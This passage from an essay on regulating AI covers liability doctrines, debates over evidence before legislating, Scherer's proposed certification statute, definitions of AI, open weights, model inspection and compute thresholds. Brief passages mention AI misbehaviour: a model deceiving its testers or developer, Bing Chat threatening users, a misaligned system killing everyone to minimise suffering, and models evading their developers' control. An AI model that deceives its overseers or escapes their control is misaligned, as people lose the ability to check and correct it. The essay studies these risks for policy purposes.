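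A self-driving car that swerves for no reason anyone can find is a harder case, because the victim cannot show who made the mistake. Dickinson suggests applying the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence, the court presumes negligence unless the defendant shows otherwise. The doctrine goes back to a case in which a barrel struck a pedestrian outside a flour dealer's shop. In 2013 a federal court let claims over suddenly accelerating Toyotas proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify a specific software bug with certainty. Courts could also hold makers of AI systems strictly liable for physical injuries, with no need to prove fault.

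Dickinson argues that special laws tend to go wrong in predictable ways. Legislators have to guess where a technology is going, large companies help write the rules, and agencies then find the rules too slow and legally risky to update. He cites elevator laws as a warning. Many American states made it illegal for anyone under eighteen to operate an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute, and New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m. Anu Bradford, a law professor who calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, also discusses how hasty rules can lock in early designs.

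The elevator supports Dickinson's argument less clearly than he suggests. Other early statutes made reasonable demands, such as safety clutches and automatic doors. The general law of the time also had a large gap. In an 1895 case that he cites, a Wisconsin court dismissed an injured person's claim against an elevator manufacturer because the two had no contract with each other. General law did adapt, but courts widely adopted strict liability for defective products only in the middle of the twentieth century, and people injured in the meantime bore the losses.

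Supporters of restraint also disagree about how settled the law is. Gurkaynak and colleagues thought that no court had developed standards for who is responsible when AI causes harm, and that the number of firms behind each system would make it hard to assign responsibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes legal liability for many AI harms as unclear. Dickinson replies that a victim who cannot prove a wrong has no claim under ordinary law either, and that private insurance can cover the loss. That reply is reasonable for car crashes, which happen often enough for insurers to price them and courts to learn from them, but nobody can price a single irreversible event from experience.

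### How much evidence should a law require?

In 2024 the debate about timing resumed, this time over whether there was enough evidence of harm to justify a law. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

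Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, put the position more carefully. The seventeen researchers wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy. They also called for incident reporting and a registry, without specifying what regulators should do about either. A version of the argument on Stanford RegLab's website warned that major legislation could do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risks.

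Others wanted stronger evidence before legislating. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. They are right that there are no past cases, but this also prevents anyone from showing that the risk is small. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many of those calling for evidence already doubted catastrophic risk, and that they were in effect asking governments to ignore it until more was known.

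*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good record can also mislead. Nine successful flights of the space shuttle *Challenger* helped lead engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect. The paper noted that five of the seventeen researchers had industry affiliations that their statement did not list. A general note that such affiliations existed was later added to the statement.

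They also compared the calls for evidence with testimony to Congress in 1965 against acting on tobacco. This comparison is not quite fair, because extensive research had already linked smoking to cancer by then, whereas the evidence on loss of control is still partial. An argument that one industry abused can also be sound in another case. The point about disclosure is much stronger, because it holds whatever anyone's motives are. If companies have the evidence and no law makes them share it, waiting does not reliably produce more of it.

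In July 2025 all seventeen researchers returned to the subject in *Science*, with three new co-authors. Their paper, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, separates risks that already cause harm, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, from risks with partial evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. It recommends that governments respond to expert disagreement about the second group by generating evidence faster. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments can help scientists form a consensus. Similarly, Casper and colleagues wanted the first aim of regulation to be finding and studying the risks.

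The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the remaining problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting on limited evidence may produce useless or harmful policies, while waiting may leave people exposed. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes that public institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, and revise their controls as they learn.

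Dickinson's objection applies here, though, because an agency may leave a rule alone if rewriting it is slow and risky. Companies can also influence what an agency learns through what *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) calls "information capture", in which regulated firms gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Both problems are worst for detailed technical rules. A short duty to test models and publish the results is easier to write and to repeal, and it would supply some of the evidence that Newsom and Lofgren found missing. In early 2025 Casper and colleagues found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States had substantial room for more evidence-seeking policies.

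## Why is AI hard to write rules for?

A legislature that decides to regulate AI must still settle what the law covers, who must obey it and how officials will check compliance. Matthew Scherer, the lawyer whose interest in the subject began with the warnings of 2014, examined these difficulties in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He concluded that AI would be exceptionally hard, though not impossible, to regulate, and he proposed a statute.

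The legal scholar John Danaher set out the reasoning more explicitly in an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He listed eight problems, the first of which is defining AI. Three arise after release: people cannot foresee what a system will do, the people responsible for it may lose control of it, and in the worst case everyone may. The other four arise during development, which can take place out of regulators' sight, be spread across teams in different places, combine separately made components, and produce systems whose workings are hard to understand.

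### Defining AI

One argument is that AI will be difficult to regulate effectively because nobody can adequately define it. Scherer supported the claim that nobody can define it adequately by reviewing the definitions in the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Some describe AI as thinking or acting like a human, and others as thinking or acting rationally, which usually means pursuing goals.

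A definition of AI based on human-like thought covers too little. Chess computers beat every human player without thinking about chess as people do, and Danaher points out that a law limited to human-like systems would miss many of those that might pose the largest risk. A definition based on tasks that seem to need intelligence keeps shifting. John McCarthy, who coined the term "AI", complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." People treated chess as a mark of intelligence until a computer beat the world champion in 1997, then decided that playing it well did not show much intelligence.

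A definition of AI based on goals is either hard to apply or too broad. If a goal is an intention, officials have to decide whether a machine can intend anything, which is a philosophical question. If a goal is just an end that somebody can state, even a simple stamping machine has one. A definition based on "acting rationally" covers the computer opponents in video games, which endanger nobody, but leaves out a system that is dangerous because it behaves irrationally and unpredictably. Scherer settled for defining AI as machines that can do tasks for which people would say a human needs intelligence, and he admitted that this was circular.

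Danaher doubted the first premise, because governments already regulate energy, medicine and transport, which are also vague terms. He suggested putting a broad definition in the statute and letting the regulator work out which systems deserve attention. But Buiten (2019) argued in *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that a vague definition leaves companies unsure whether a rule binds them. She asked, for example, whether a car that automatically keeps its distance from the car in front is autonomous enough to count as AI. She wanted lawmakers to address the concrete risks of machine-learning algorithms, such as flawed training data, instead of "AI" in general. Her advice suits harms that people already understand, but a regulator looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet needs something closer to Danaher's broad definition.

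### Surprises and loss of control

AI is hard to fit into negligence law partly because it can produce results that nobody foresaw. Pathologists suspected that the tissue around a breast tumour might help them predict how a patient would fare, but C-Path, a machine-learning program, found that it was a better guide than the cancer cells themselves, which contradicted prevailing medical thought. Developers want surprises like this one, but negligence law covers only foreseeable harm. A system that goes on learning after its sale may respond to experiences its designer never knew about. A court might treat those experiences as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that frees the designer from liability, which could leave the victim without compensation.

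Danaher did not think this problem was particularly serious, because the law also has strict liability and vicarious liability (holding one person responsible for what another does). Courts and legislatures could extend both to AI. That would compensate victims but would not help anyone predict what a system will do.

Scherer distinguished a local loss of control, in which the people legally responsible for an AI system can no longer control it, from a general loss, in which nobody can. Either could begin with something ordinary, such as a corrupted file, a security breach or a machine that acts too fast for people to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and did enormous economic damage in a very short time. Exchanges can, at least in theory, reverse trades, but much of what AI might do in other industries cannot be undone.

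AI is also hard to write rules for because a system's objective can differ from what its designers meant, a problem called misalignment. Scherer uses Russell and Norvig's example of a system whose goal is to minimise human suffering. People find ways to suffer even in paradise, so the system's best option is to kill everyone. It might do so even if it could correctly identify what its designers meant. Scherer assumed that programmers write a system's objectives, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) states that objectives can also arise from training data, in which case there may be no written instruction to check.

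### Four problems during development

Preventing a general loss of control over AI calls for rules that take effect before harm occurs. Scherer thought such rules would be harder to apply to AI than to nuclear plants and chemical factories, which were so expensive and visible that officials knew whom to regulate and where.

AI development can be *discreet*, meaning it needs little visible infrastructure. A person with an ordinary computer could work on AI in a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. It can also be *diffuse*, with contributors who live far apart and belong to no common organisation. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. Nine people made nineteen changes to it on 2 April 2015, and those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India.

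Development is *discrete* when people design a system's parts without coordination. For example, a programmer who writes image-recognition code for sorting holiday photographs cannot know that a company will later build it into a drone. The finished system may also be *opaque*. A company that buys a software component often cannot see the code inside it, so everyone further down the chain can miss a defect. By contrast, a car has about 30,000 parts, but its designers, the suppliers and ordinary mechanics understand how they work together.

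These features also make rules easier to avoid, because a firm can move its work abroad. After an accident, a court may face many possible defendants, some of whom finished their part years before anyone thought of the product.

Scherer had answers to much of this. Courts had long divided blame among the makers of car parts, and a statute could require companies to publish their code. He also noticed that large companies were taking the lead. Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind in January 2014, and if advanced AI needed enormous computing power, only governments and big corporations might be able to build it. Danaher worried most about opaque and diffuse development. Regulating diffuse development requires countries to coordinate their rules, and he found their record on climate change and nuclear weapons discouraging.

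### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Scherer next asked which public body should regulate AI. Legislatures have the strongest democratic claim, so he proposed that they make the decisions about values, such as how much public risk is acceptable and whether people should always make some police and military decisions. But legislators rarely know the technology and have little time to learn it. After the 2012 elections, the House Democrats' campaign committee advised new members to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls.

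An agency can hire specialists, investigate on its own initiative and set rules before harm occurs. But when a technology is new, the few people who understand it can earn more in the private sector, so the agency struggles to hire them when it needs them most. AI research has also changed direction repeatedly, and experts on one generation of systems may misjudge the next.

Courts are good at establishing what happened in a single accident, but they have to wait for it to happen. Lawyers pick cases for the money they might win, so there could be many lawsuits over self-driving cars and few over riskier systems. Each side can also hire an expert to support almost any position. The jury hears a lot about the product's part in one injury but very little about its benefits to everyone else.

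### One accident under Scherer's statute

Scherer's proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act accordingly divides the work between the legislature and a new agency. The legislature sets the purpose of keeping AI safe, secure, under human control and aligned with human interests. The agency defines AI, subject to the legislature's approval, and certifies systems as safe. To get a certificate, a developer hands over the complete source code and test results, and the agency then runs its own tests. Certification is voluntary, and the agency cannot ban a system that lacks it, so the incentive to seek certification comes from liability.

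Suppose one company designs driving software for forklifts, a second builds the forklifts, and a warehouse operates one. The forklift learns a shortcut across the loading bay and hits a visiting lorry driver, whose losses come to $2 million.

If the agency has certified the forklift's AI system, the driver must prove that somebody designed, made or operated it negligently. If, for example, the designer never tested the software near pedestrians, the driver wins and the agency has to publish a report, much as American investigators do after a plane crash. If all the companies are insolvent, a fund the agency runs pays instead. But if everyone took reasonable care and the shortcut was a genuine surprise, the driver gets nothing under the act.

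If the system has no certificate, liability is strict, so the driver does not have to prove carelessness. Liability is also joint and several, so the driver can collect the full $2 million from any one of the three companies. If the warehouse pays, it must sue the other two for their shares. The warehouse therefore has a strong reason not to buy uncertified forklifts, even though it wrote none of the software.

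If a dealer had altered a certified forklift before selling it, the court would decide when the forklift stopped matching the certified version. Companies involved before that point would keep their limited liability, and those involved afterwards would face strict liability.

The scheme is clever, but it gives people hurt by a certified system a weaker legal claim. It also relies on companies' fear of being sued, which works when the damages are $2 million but adds little deterrence against a disaster larger than the company could pay for. Scherer accepted that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, governments might need something like the FDA's system for drugs, which forbids sale before approval.

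In a second essay for IEET, Danaher raised two more objections. If AI systems do things that nobody anticipates, an agency's staff are poorly placed to certify them as safe. And a scattered group that doesn't intend to sell a consumer product might ignore the scheme. He still thought the scheme would probably be better than nothing.

### Is AI development still easy to hide?

Scherer was right that computing power might matter. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act. At the speeds Scherer cited, that many operations would take a typical laptop of 2012 about 63 million years and the fastest supercomputer of 2015 about 94 years. Developers now train frontier models in large data centres full of specialised chips, and few firms can afford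 to do so. An early version of New York's law, which the New York State Senate published, mainly covered models whose computing had cost more than $100 million.

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than an individual has at home. The best chips are also scarce, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments give access to the latest ones only to developers who accept oversight. This restriction, together with the difficulty of obtaining enough computing power, would discourage secret training runs. Of the eight problems, invisible development has therefore become one of the least convincing for frontier models.

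Officials can find a data centre and still not know what its owner is training there, or how staff use a model before its release. California's legislature recognised that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous too. If they did, regulators would have many more developers to find.

### Open weights

Diffuse development is a bigger problem than it was in 2016, for a reason Scherer did not discuss. Few organisations can train a frontier model, but once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain the model. A government can make a company suspend access to its own model, as the US administration did with Anthropic, but it has no such control over copies of published weights.

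The new laws handle openly released models awkwardly. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. A person who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards with a little extra training seems to fall outside that definition. The law's section on protecting weights from tampering and theft covers only unreleased weights. In Europe, the AI Act exempts open-source systems unless an organisation brings them to market or they fall under the Act's rules on prohibited uses, high-risk uses or transparency, according to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025).

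Some of a model's abilities can also spread without its weights through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. An early version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covered models distilled from frontier models. The definition in the amended version does not mention them, so a distilled model counts only if its own training passes the threshold.

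Publishing weights does help oversight, because outside researchers can study the model without the developer's permission. Scherer mentioned "AI sunshine laws" that would make companies publish their code so that the public could look for dangers. But a public authority that wants to prevent misuse has to act before the developer publishes the weights. This is a strong argument for ex ante rules, though it gives open-source developers an equally strong reason to fear them.

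### Can anyone inspect a model?

Scherer's agency would have received the complete source code. For a modern model, this would reveal less than he hoped, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are set during training. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) ranks systems from level 0 to level 4 by how much data shapes them. At level 0, people write all the rules. A decision tree is at level 3, and an inspector can still read the rules it has learned. Large language models are at level 4, where training determines even the internal features the model uses to represent its input. Nobody designed those features, so an inspector cannot look them up in a design document.

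Inspectors can test how a model behaves instead. But *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) points out that a system that gives consistent answers on familiar data may be consistently wrong when the data change. A model might also mislead its testers. California's legislature took this possibility seriously enough to require developers to report incidents in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Buiten adds that explaining an algorithm well enough to inform a court could take considerable engineering work and make the algorithm less accurate.

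AI auditors are also in short supply. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits by outside firms, but only from 2030, to give the AI auditing industry, which a state Assembly analysis called "nascent," time to grow. Under the enacted law, large developers must describe how they use outside assessors but do not have to hire any.

California considered creating a specialist regulator like the one Scherer proposed. An early version of SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set up a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers' risk assessments, according to another California Assembly analysis. After the veto, Newsom turned to outside experts instead, convening a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other academics, according to the California Senate. Under SB 53, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency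 Services, which was not set up to study AI.

New York has gone further with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act creates an office inside the state's financial regulator and requires the largest developers to pay its running costs. This protects the office's budget from an unwilling legislature, but the office will still have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies it oversees. Danaher warned that staff might also move back and forth between regulator and industry.

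### How recent laws define AI

The EU's AI Act applies to any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The system must do this for "explicit or implicit objectives", so the EU's definition uses goals despite Scherer's objection. The European Commission avoids the puzzle about intention by explaining that people can deduce an implicit objective from how a system behaves. The definition must then rely on the word "infers" to exclude the stamping machine.

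Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, the definition also excludes spreadsheets and chess programs that search through moves using fixed rules, but it covers a spam filter that learns from labelled emails. The guidelines treat many years of use as one sign that a system falls outside the definition, which resembles McCarthy's complaint that people stop calling something AI once it works.

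Credit scoring shows how much can depend on the definition of AI. Many lenders add up points from a scorecard. In Poretschkin's example, a monthly income above 10,000 adds 5 points, and two or more late payments subtract 29. Lenders often set the points by logistic regression, an old statistical method that fits a formula to past data. The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but the guidelines seem to place logistic regression outside the definition of AI. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that this contradicts the Act and that such systems remain covered. Poretschkin finds both readings possible, and adds that the answer may depend on how the whole scorecard was built, including how much of it human experts decided by hand.

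However, these disputes all concern simple systems, and nobody doubts that a large language model is AI. The difficulty of defining AI is therefore a reason to worry about general AI laws that regulate banks and employers, but it is a weak reason to leave the most capable models unregulated.

For those models, legislators have to define the frontier instead. California and New York define an AI model almost as broadly as the EU defines an AI system, and in nearly the same words. The definition has little practical effect, because the duties apply only to developers above a compute threshold. Nevada's 2011 definition also had little effect. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of frontier AI. Some definitions compare a model with the best existing ones, some ask whether it could be dangerous, and others count training compute. *The California Report on Frontier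 AI Policy* (2025), by Newsom's working group, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Danger is what matters, but a company can count the operations used to train a model much more easily than it can assess how dangerous the model is.

Even the word "model" may become outdated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that the EU's rules for the most capable AI apply to models and not to systems, although developers no longer get all their progress from pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) deliberately includes systems in its definition of frontier AI, which covers anything no more than a year behind the best on broad tests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that corporations are unlikely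 to become outdated as quickly as a way of building AI, which is a further reason to regulate the company instead. California and New York already do this in part, reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but a small firm with a dangerous model escapes those duties.

The two states' definition of catastrophic risk is closer to what Scherer feared. It includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which is roughly what he called local loss of control. But it covers only a "foreseeable" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did, so the foreseeability problem remains in a law meant to deal with it.

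California has at least adopted Scherer's idea of revising definitions regularly. Each year, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. As in Scherer's plan, the legislature has the final say. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

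## Does computer hardware improve too fast for law to keep up?

Computers have become exponentially more powerful since the 1960s, and people have drawn opposite conclusions about AI law from this trend. Some argue that lawmakers should act early because the trend will bring dangerous AI sooner than they expect, while others argue that lawmakers should hold off because any AI statute will be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

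The case for acting early depends on more computing power making AI more capable, and on more capable AI being harder to control. The case for holding back depends on the law's wording being tied to hardware, because a statute goes out of date only when something it refers to changes. Both arguments could be right, in which case legislators should pass laws early and keep fast-changing details out of them.

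### From Moore's law to the pacing problem

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. This pattern, known as Moore's law, is an observation about the industry rather than a law of physics, but it held for decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil saw it as part of a longer trend: computing had grown exponentially for over a century as one kind of machine replaced another. He expected the trend to outlast silicon chips and lead, around 2045, to the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow.

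In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the American law professor John McGinnis brought these projections into legal scholarship. He expected hardware to equal the human brain between 2025 and 2030, or by the middle of the century if progress slowed. He saw this acceleration as a reason to act early, but he opposed heavy regulation. He argued that armies would want better computers whatever the law said, and that nobody could verify a treaty on research that needs so little equipment. He wanted the US government to fund research on "friendly AI" instead, through panels of scientists like those that award medical grants. His objection to regulation came mainly from military rivalry, so it would apply even if chips improved slowly.

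In 2009 the writer Larry Downes proposed a "law of disruption", which holds that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". The law professor Gary Marchant helped establish the name "pacing problem" for this gap in a book he co-edited in 2011. He attributed the gap both to fields such as genetics and robotics, which were developing faster than ever, and to government oversight, which had become slow and rigid.

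Marchant wanted to close the gap between technology and law, but others came to see it as useful. Adam Thierer, who opposed advance regulation and had criticised Weaver, quoted Downes in a 2018 article for The Bridge. Thierer thought innovators were broadly right to see a "pacing benefit" in the gap, because it keeps old rules from holding back new products. He recommended soft law for technologies that still needed oversight.

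### The bottle of bacteria

Something that doubles every d years grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t years, so small differences in d matter a lot over long periods. McGinnis cited a projection that computers would become a million times more powerful in thirty years. That is correct if their power doubles every 18 months, because 2^(30/1.5) is 2^20, or about 1.05 million. If it doubles every two years, the increase over thirty years is 2^15, or about 33,000 times.

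The physicist Albert Bartlett explained this kind of growth with an example that Gurkaynak and colleagues repeat. A bottle contains one bacterium at 11:00, the number doubles every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59. At 11:55, five doublings before noon, it is only 1/32 full, or about 3%, and the coming lack of space would be easy to miss.

Now suppose the bacteria need five minutes to find another bottle. They have to start looking at 11:55, when 97% of their bottle is still empty. More generally, if a quantity doubles every d years and a response takes L years, people have to start responding when the quantity is at 2^(−L/d) of the dangerous level. A slow legislature or a short doubling time makes that fraction tiny.

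Gurkaynak and colleagues advise waiting to legislate until AI passes a threshold ability test, but this is hard to reconcile with their own example of the Human Genome Project. After seven years, the project had mapped 1% of the genome, and critics predicted that it would take 700 years. It finished seven years later. Going from 1% to 100% takes fewer than seven doublings. A legislator who took this example seriously would start drafting while AI still seemed to have made little progress, which is roughly when the paper advises against legislating.

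Their best defence is that powerful hardware does not by itself produce general intelligence. They noted that China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer could do 34 quadrillion calculations a second, more than three times their figure for a human brain, yet had no general intelligence. If software is the bottleneck, no one can use the growth of computing power to predict when dangerous AI will arrive. That position is reasonable, but it weakens their own warning, based on Moore's law and Kurzweil's theory, that superintelligence could take people by surprise.

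Nobody knows how much computing power a system would need to escape human control, but the faster computing power grows, the less this uncertainty affects the predicted date. If an estimate of the required computing power is 1,000 times too low and computing power doubles every two years, the predicted date is about 20 years too early. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the same error makes the date a little over four years too early, which is less time than the EU has needed to bring its AI Act fully into effect.

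### How fast has AI computing grown?

Moore's law has been a poor guide to AI because training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown much faster. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI and updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, is equivalent to only about 1.4-fold a year.

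Most of the difference came from higher spending. Since 2023, each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Together, these imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year (1.49 × 3.5), which is close to the measured rate. People using Moore's law in 2010 or 2016 could predict fairly well how chips would improve, but not how much companies would spend.

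The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the first of the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, about 6.6 years later. The table shows how much each quantity would grow in that time if its growth rate stayed constant.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 6.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power under a two-year doubling | 1.41× | 2 years | about 10× |
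| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | about 14× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | about 420× |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | about 41,000× |

The figure in the last row is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold annual growth in training compute, which compounds to between 9,400-fold and 137,000-fold over the period.

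Better algorithms and training data also reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability each year. In February 2026 Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimated the reduction at around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold. The evidence is thin because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. In one direct comparison Ho discusses, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than the older GPT-3 on a standard knowledge test after the same amount of training compute, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Over 6.6 years, Ho's range would run from about a hundredfold to more than a hundred billionfold, which is too wide to predict precisely when a law will go out of date.

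These numbers also don't measure how badly a law fits, because exponential growth in computing does not have to mean exponential growth in whatever the law is about. Training compute may grow 41,000-fold without making the AI Act obsolete at the same rate. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, for example, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, though the scale of such an index is somewhat arbitrary.

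The Act did go out of date in one important way before it became law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, recounts that the original proposal sorted AI systems by risk. Parliament and the EU's member governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind ChatGPT. This episode supports both sides, because the draft missed the most important development in the field but legislators added it before the final text came out in July 2024.

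Growth may also slow. The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the world has added AI chips, which they can do only while others still own a large share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the top companies may hold a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on chip production. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production further would take dramatic economic changes.

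### Does speed make law futile?

Gregory Dickinson, who defends general law, made a recent version of the argument from speed when he warned that a rule tailored to one form of digital deception may be useless or even counterproductive by the time it takes effect. His longest example of a law that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish people who broke into sensitive computer systems, and in 1996 extended it to practically every machine connected to the internet. The act also covers anyone who "exceeds authorized access". Once most people used a computer at work, this could plausibly include an employee who checked personal email against company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject such readings until 2021, by six votes to three.

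The act aged badly, but a more general law might not have done better. Its trouble came from loose wording and a deliberate extension as well as from the spread of computers. Dickinson would rather leave new technology to broad standards and the courts, yet the courts took 25 years after the extension to settle what a broad phrase in the act meant.

Thierer's example of the pacing problem raises the same difficulty. The US government tried to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s, and the case dragged on until, in his view, competing web browsers had made it moot. But the government was enforcing antitrust law, which dates from 1890 and does not mention software. If technology can change too fast for even a general law that officials enforce after the harm, its speed is no special reason to avoid new statutes. It may even favour rules that apply before release, because officials can apply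 them without waiting for a trial.

Many duties also do not depend on hardware. A duty to report that a model has escaped its developer's control would matter just as much if chips were a thousand times faster. But faster hardware can quickly make a duty obsolete if it applies only above a certain number of operations. The futility argument is convincing for such thresholds and for detailed technical requirements, but these are only part of what an AI law could contain.

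A law that works for only three years can also be useful. At fivefold growth a year, training compute grows 125-fold in that time. If people may lose control of AI during those years, the law will be in force when it is most needed.

### Ways to keep a law current

A legislature can put the duty in the statute and let an agency change the details. The EU did this with the training compute threshold above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the Commission can revise the threshold by delegated act, a legal instrument that does not need Parliament's full approval. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

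American agencies have a harder time making rules. Dickinson describes how Congress, presidents and courts have added so many required analyses and reviews that even routine rules take a lot of time and legal work, a problem scholars call ossification. Agency lawyers may also reshape a rule to survive lawsuits they anticipate. A statute could reduce the burden by giving the agency a single number to adjust and a simple procedure for adjusting it.

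Broad standards age more slowly than precise rules because they leave the details to whoever applies them later. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Drivers generally prefer the posted limit because they know what it requires. Montana used a standard of reasonable speed from 1995 to 1998, when the state's supreme court found it too vague. A duty to take "reasonable care" against losing control of AI would be similarly vague, since the field has few settled practices for a court to compare a developer's conduct with. Standards can also age. Congress tried to write the Copyright Act of 1976 in technology-neutral terms, but home video recorders and streaming still led to disputes it had not foreseen.

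A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This addresses the worry that bad early rules will last forever, but it also ends good rules if the legislature is deadlocked or has lost interest. The US ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, although the weapons had not changed much in ten years. For AI, a compulsory review seems safer than automatic expiry. Under California's annual review of its definitions, the existing text stays in force until legislators change it.

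### Is the lag a fact of nature?

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar who studies science and the law, objects to the "law lag" story, in which technology advances by itself and law can only react. She argues that this story presents a choice as a fact of nature. Governments shape what people invent when they grant patents, fund research and decide who pays for accidents.

The record on AI gives her considerable support. Training compute grew so fast mainly because companies chose to spend more on it, and spending on that scale is easy to notice. Epoch AI finds that a data centre drawing a gigawatt, roughly enough power for a million American homes, takes about two years to build. A government could therefore anticipate much larger training runs by monitoring data centre construction.

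Even Thierer's explanation of the pacing problem is largely political. Besides Moore's law, he blames the public's appetite for new products and the American government's habit of adding new programmes without removing old ones, neither of which is a property of computers.

Some of the delay in Europe had similarly ordinary causes. The Commission asked two standards bodies in 2023 to write technical standards for high-risk AI, and according to the European Parliament's briefing, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026. The law that postponed the duties cited this delay as one reason. Thierer expects soft-law tools, including industry standards, to be more flexible than regulation, and the delay is some evidence against that. The EU also chooses how many people it hires to enforce the law. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday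 with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before the EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models.

Jasanoff's objection has limits because a law that binds 27 countries needs negotiation, and the people it affects ought to have time to respond to it. Some of the three years between the AI Act's proposal and its publication were useful, but training compute increases more than a hundredfold in that time if it grows fivefold a year. Governments can shorten the lag by hiring people and setting deadlines, but they probably cannot remove it without giving up consultation that makes laws better and more legitimate.

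### Compute thresholds

Legislators have also tried to use hardware growth to their advantage by setting compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which legal duties begin. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform during training). The American executive order of October 2023 set one ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and California and New York later chose the same number.

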